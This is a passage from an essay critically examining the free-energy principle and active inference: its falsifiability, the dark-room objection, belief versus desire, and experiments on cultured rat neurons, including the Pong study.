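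This would explain why the principle seems to support incompatible views. Andrews lists models based on it that treat the mind as representing the world and others that deny this, as well as both materialist and dualist models. In *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, Bruineberg finds that the resulting account of agency also depends on whether one reads the principle as a theory of unconscious reasoning, self-regulation or skilled engagement with an environment. If the mathematics fits all these accounts, it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

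In a 2018 paper, Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright considered whether the free-energy principle was just a modeller's tool. They set that possibility aside and assumed that the principle's probabilities were objective features of organisms, since Friston seemed to interpret them that way. Andrews objects that this assumption needed an argument. But Colombo and Wright had a reason to examine the stronger reading, because it was the one on which the principle would explain life and mind. Friston's co-authors had written in 2018 that the principle "explains, from first principles" how living systems resist decay, a sentence that Andrews also criticises.

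Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reject the charge that they mistake their map for the territory. They say their theory describes systems that look as if they carry maps of their surroundings, so attributing a model to a system is part of that description. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) calls the free-energy principle "a map of any possible map whatsoever" of, or held by, a physical system. Ramstead and colleagues also accept that no experiment could falsify the principle itself.

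This answers the accusation of confusion, but only by dropping the claim that made the principle interesting as a theory of agency. If the systems only look as if they infer, we can say that of both a person and a hut, and we still need some other account of how they differ.

A principle that can't be false may still be useful. The forum post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, and adds that every proven theorem is one too. The Pythagorean theorem is useful, but a carpenter can apply it to a roof only after checking that the roof has a right angle. Similarly, anyone applying the free-energy principle to an animal has to check for the blanket and the steady pattern, and an animal that grows, ages and dies has a steady pattern only roughly and for a while.

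*Response to Karl Friston* defends the free-energy principle as an idealisation, like Galileo's claim that a ball rolling down one slope will climb another to the same height. Friction stops real balls from reaching that height, but Galileo's law still explains their motion because they come closer to it as the slopes are made smoother. This defence needs to identify what corresponds to friction in an organism, so that experimenters can reduce it and see whether the organism comes closer to minimising free energy.

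### The dark room

In a recent book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that if organisms minimised surprise, they would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. He concludes that "There's more to life than that," as quoted in a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

The standard reply appears in a 2012 paper by Friston, Chris Thornton and Andy Clark, and again in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*. The reply distinguishes how varied an agent's sensations are from how improbable they are under the agent's model. Suppose the dark room always looks the same, while a street shows four sights equally often. The entropy of what the agent sees is 0 in the room and 1.386 nats in the street. But a person's model may give darkness a probability of only 1% and divide the rest equally among the four sights, while a bat's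 model may give it 90%.

| Model | Average surprisal in the dark room | Average surprisal in the street |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.605 | 1.396 |
| Bat | 0.105 | 3.689 |

The person leaves and the bat stays. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* also uses the bat to argue that what counts as surprising depends on the kind of creature.

The reply removes the contradiction, since a surprise minimiser need not like the dark. But the person and the bat differ only in the probabilities we gave them. If our only reason for giving the person 1% is that people leave dark rooms, then the model restates the behaviour, just as log-probabilities fit any set of choice frequencies. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone raised a similar worry in 2020. A theorist can account for eating, dancing or giving to charity by supposing that the person predicted she would do it, and could account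 for the opposite behaviour just as easily.

One can answer that people have evolved to expect food, warmth and company, because those who were content to sit in the dark left fewer descendants. This is a good explanation of why people leave dark rooms, but it is an explanation by natural selection, and the prior probability in the model records the result. A biologist could explain the same behaviour by saying that evolution gave people a desire for food and company. The probability adds something only if it leads to predictions that the word "desire" does not.

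Learning is a less promising source for these priors. Suppose a prisoner's model starts from 100 remembered days, one of them dark, and he then spends 900 days in darkness. If he counts every day equally, he now gives darkness a probability of 90.1%. His model is almost the same as the bat's, so he should be content to stay. Real prisoners come to expect their cells but still want to leave. To explain why he still wants the light, the theorist must assume that some of his priors don't change with the evidence.

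Friston had used priors differently two years before the dark-room paper. In *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010), he answered Thornton's question about ambiguous sensations by saying that priors resolve them. When a shadow could be a cat or a bag, for example, the viewer's prior helps her decide which. That prior should change when she learns that the neighbourhood has no cats, but the prior that gets her out of the dark room must not change in the same way.

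Curiosity is another possible answer to the dark room problem, because expected free energy also rewards information. An agent that doesn't know what is outside has a reason to look. That reason disappears once it has learned all it can about the street, but a person who knows the street well still goes out to buy food. Curiosity can explain some departures from the room, but a lasting reason to leave has to come from the agent's preferences.

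### Does a preferred distribution abolish desire?

Philosophers usually distinguish belief from desire by what should change when either fails to match the world. A person who believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none should change her belief, whereas a person who wants milk in the fridge and finds none has a reason to put some there. According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, beliefs and desires are separate mental states and nobody acts without a desire. Colombo (2017) states in the subtitle of the chapter *Social motivation in computational neuroscience* that if brains are prediction machines, the Humean theory is false.

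Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that theories based on prediction leave important parts of behaviour unexplained because they don't distinguish beliefs from desires. In these theories, the brain can revise a prediction to fit the senses, or move the body so that the senses fit the prediction. Which it does depends on the precision, or weight, it gives to the prediction and to the sensory input, so a heavily weighted prediction acts like a desire and a lightly weighted one acts like a belief.

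*Active inference and speech motor control* explains why this causes trouble. Suppose someone's hand is at 0 cm and she wants to move it to a cup at 20 cm. Her brain predicts that the hand is at 20 cm, her senses indicate 0 cm, and the brain takes a weighted average of the two, with weights that add up to 1. If the prediction has a weight of 0.9, it is strong enough to produce the movement, but the brain estimates that the hand is already at 18 cm. If the prediction has a weight of 0.1, the estimate is a more accurate 2 cm, but the brain revises the prediction to match the senses and the hand doesn't move. People know that the hand hasn't arrived yet and correct the movement if something knocks it off course, so they need to represent both where the hand is and where it should be.

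Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reply that the objection does not apply to active inference models of decisions. They concede that models of motor control need not contain desires, but in a model of decisions the agent has a preferred distribution as well as predictions about where each policy will lead. Someone planning a picnic can expect rain with a probability of 0.9 while her preferred distribution gives sunshine 0.9. If a worse forecast raises the probability of rain to 0.99, her preferred distribution stays the same. For Smith and colleagues, the agent desires what its preferred distribution favours, and the more strongly the distribution favours an outcome, the stronger the desire for it. They illustrate this with simulations of an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons.

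The reply is convincing for these models. Writing preferences as probabilities doesn't turn them into beliefs, just as writing a debt and a temperature as negative numbers doesn't make them the same kind of thing. The preferred distribution is a desire because the agent uses it to choose policies and doesn't revise it in response to evidence about the weather. But accepting the reply means giving up the simplification that attracted many people to the theory, since the agent again needs both beliefs and desires.

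*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* therefore distinguishes two theories. "Optimistic" predictive processing reduces every desire to a belief-like prediction that good things will happen. "Preference" predictive processing has separate desire-like states, as do reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory. Only the optimistic theory requires a new account of motivation, and it is the version weakened by the objection about the hand.

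A defender of the single kind of state can say that some predictions take priority over others. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call these "first priors" and connect them with the feelings through which a person makes sense of her situation. But priority alone doesn't make a prediction a desire. A woman may be more certain that she will grow old than of almost anything else, without wanting it or doing anything to bring it about. Feeling may explain why some predictions are desires, but then feeling, rather than priority, distinguishes her goals from her other firm expectations.

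### Reward as a separate factor

In *The utilitarian brain*, Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2024) argue that free energy can't replace utility in a theory of the brain. They find that attempts to explain decision-making solely as reducing prediction error and uncertainty fail to account for behaviour in certain diagnostic, predictive and multi-armed bandit tasks. In a bandit task, a person chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payout rates. Hemmatian and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of an adequate notion of subjective preference.

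The dark-room objection applies to slot machines as well. Suppose a player has learned that one machine pays out 90% of the time, a second 50% and a third 5%. The entropies of their results are 0.325, 0.693 and 0.199 nats. A player who wanted only to predict the result would choose the third machine, which almost never pays. To make her choose the first, we have to assume that she prefers winning, and we can't infer that from the machines' statistics.

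Friston's current models do specify what the organism prefers, through the preferred distribution, so the criticism applies to versions that try to do without an independent preference. Hemmatian and colleagues propose a framework with two factors, information and reward, that can include any free-energy model and lets experimenters compare how much each factor contributes. If the factors are added together, the result looks much like expected free energy with a preferred distribution built from a utility function. The remaining disagreement is about where the reward comes from. In the two-factor framework, it is a separate fact about the organism that experimenters have to measure, whereas on the reductive view it should follow from the free-energy principle.

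Colombo and Wright reached a similar verdict in 2017 from research on dopamine. They compared three hypotheses about what dopamine neurons do: underlie pleasure, make things attractive, or signal the difference between expected and received reward. They concluded that the evidence supported several explanations and did not justify claiming that one theory covered them all. This is evidence against a claim of unification, but a free-energy model might still be right about a particular circuit.

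### Purpose, mechanism and intervention

We can explain a behaviour by describing how it benefits the system, what mechanism produces it, or what would happen if somebody changed part of the system. The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for example, swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles to a new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of sugar is rising. The benefit is that it ends up where there is more food. The mechanism is a chain of proteins from receptors on its surface to the motors that turn its flagella. If a biologist deletes the gene for one of these proteins, CheY, the bacterium stops tumbling and can no longer steer towards food.

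A free-energy model usually describes what an efficient system with a given model and given preferences would do. Gottwald and Braun distinguish mechanistic interpretations, in which the calculation represents what the agent does while reasoning, from "as if" interpretations, in which it only helps us describe the resulting behaviour. A bacterium, for example, might steer as if it were minimising expected free energy even though none of its proteins computes anything like it. Andrews agrees with the philosopher Daniel Williams that the free-energy principle provides no information about how self-organisation comes about.

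*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) shows how much a predictive description can leave out. It compares small networks whose units are on or off. At each step, every unit copies the state of one unit, possibly itself, with 75% probability and otherwise takes the opposite state. In one network, three units form a ring. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself.

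In both networks, if all three units are on, each has a 75% chance of being on at the next step. The networks therefore have the same distribution over next states, and the same expected free energy if we give both the same preferences and observation model. With equal preferences for all states, the expected free energy is 0.566 bits. Now suppose that in the ring the first unit copies the third, the second copies the first, and the third copies the second. Suppose also that an experimenter switches off the third unit.

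| Chance of being on at the next step | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either network, starting with all units on | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Ring, after switching off the third unit | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Pair and single unit, after switching off the third unit | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The intervention reveals a difference in wiring that was not apparent from the original predictions. Tanabe measures this difference with integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. It depends on how much cutting a system into parts reduces the system's causal powers. Integrated information is 0.494 for the ring and zero for the other network as a whole, because that network's third unit is not connected to the other two.

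The result concerns one step from one chosen state. A model of all the transitions would distinguish the networks, and Tanabe doesn't claim that active inference can't represent such a model. Tanabe's second warning applies more widely. When inference is exact, the minimum of variational free energy equals minus the log-probability of the data, so one can rewrite any log-probability as a free energy. This rewriting gives no evidence that a system contains a generative model, updates beliefs or reduces free energy through its physical workings.

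### Inference in cultured neurons

A series of experiments on rat neurons in a dish tried to find such evidence. In 2015, researchers sent electrical pulses to a culture in patterns that mixed two hidden signals, and found that some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* calls the results "entirely consistent with the free-energy principle". This is a modest claim, because many other results would also be consistent with the principle. The paper also attributes the learning to a modified form of Hebbian plasticity, in which connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, then simulated an ideal Bayesian observer and asked whether its responses could account for the recorded ones.

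Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger test in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*. Two hidden sources were each on or off in each trial, and 32 electrodes delivered the pulses. Half of the electrodes followed the first source with a probability of 75% and the second with 25%, and these probabilities were reversed for the other half. When only the first source was on, about 12 electrodes in the first half and 4 in the second gave a pulse. No single electrode identified the source, so a neuron had to combine input from many electrodes to respond to one source and ignore the other. During 100 sessions, groups of neurons became selective for each source.

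The researchers also used drugs to make the cultures more or less excitable, and both changes disrupted the separation of the sources. In the free-energy model, a neuron's firing threshold corresponds to a prior belief about how often a source is on, so a drug that makes neurons fire too readily acts like a prior that is too high.

To interpret the recordings, Isomura and colleagues assumed a standard type of network, with particular equations for firing and for changes in connections. Earlier mathematical work had shown that such a network reduces a variational free energy. They estimated the thresholds and early connection strengths from the first ten sessions, then predicted how the connections and responses would develop if the network continued to reduce free energy. These predictions agreed with what they later observed.

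The later course of learning was therefore a prediction that could have failed, because the early sessions did not determine the later ones. This is much better evidence than fitting a free energy to a complete set of recordings. The form of the network and its correspondence with Bayesian inference were still assumptions, and the thresholds and starting connections came from the data.

The success supports the equations for firing and plasticity. Its support for inference is less clear, because those equations are mathematically equivalent to the free-energy model in this case. A physiologist could have estimated the same thresholds, used the same learning rule and predicted the same responses without any Bayesian theory. She could also have predicted that the drugs would cause problems, since they change how easily neurons fire. The Bayesian description does add an explanation of why the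 learning rule is a good one for separating mixed signals. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* says that the experiment demonstrated that these networks perform variational Bayesian inference. That is fair if it means that their learning solves the problem in the way that variational inference would, but the experiment doesn't show that the neurons contain beliefs over and above their thresholds and connections.

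An experimenter could distinguish the two descriptions by making one source much more frequent than the other. If the network adjusts its priors, its thresholds should shift to match the new frequencies, at roughly the speed at which evidence about those frequencies accumulates. A physiological model with fixed thresholds predicts no such shift. If the thresholds moved as the Bayesian model requires, the idea of a prior would have led to a correct prediction that the simpler model did not make.

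The experiment also provides no evidence about desire. The neurons' responses couldn't alter the stimulation schedule, so the cultures had no actions to choose, and neither source was better for them than the other.

Brett Kagan and colleagues, including Friston, gave cultures of neurons some control over a game based on Pong in a 2022 experiment. Activity in one region of the culture moved the paddle, and electrodes signalled the ball's position. The culture received a brief, predictable stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation when it missed. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball. The researchers reported that performance improved within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions.

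This comes closer to agency because the culture's own activity affected which stimulation it received, but a simpler explanation is still possible. Bursts of irregular stimulation might disrupt the activity patterns that preceded misses and leave those that preceded hits intact, so hits would become more frequent even if the neurons predicted nothing. An experiment could test this by comparing irregular bursts that differ after each miss with equally irregular bursts that are identical after every miss. Both would disturb the neurons about equally, but after some practice only the varying bursts would be surprising.
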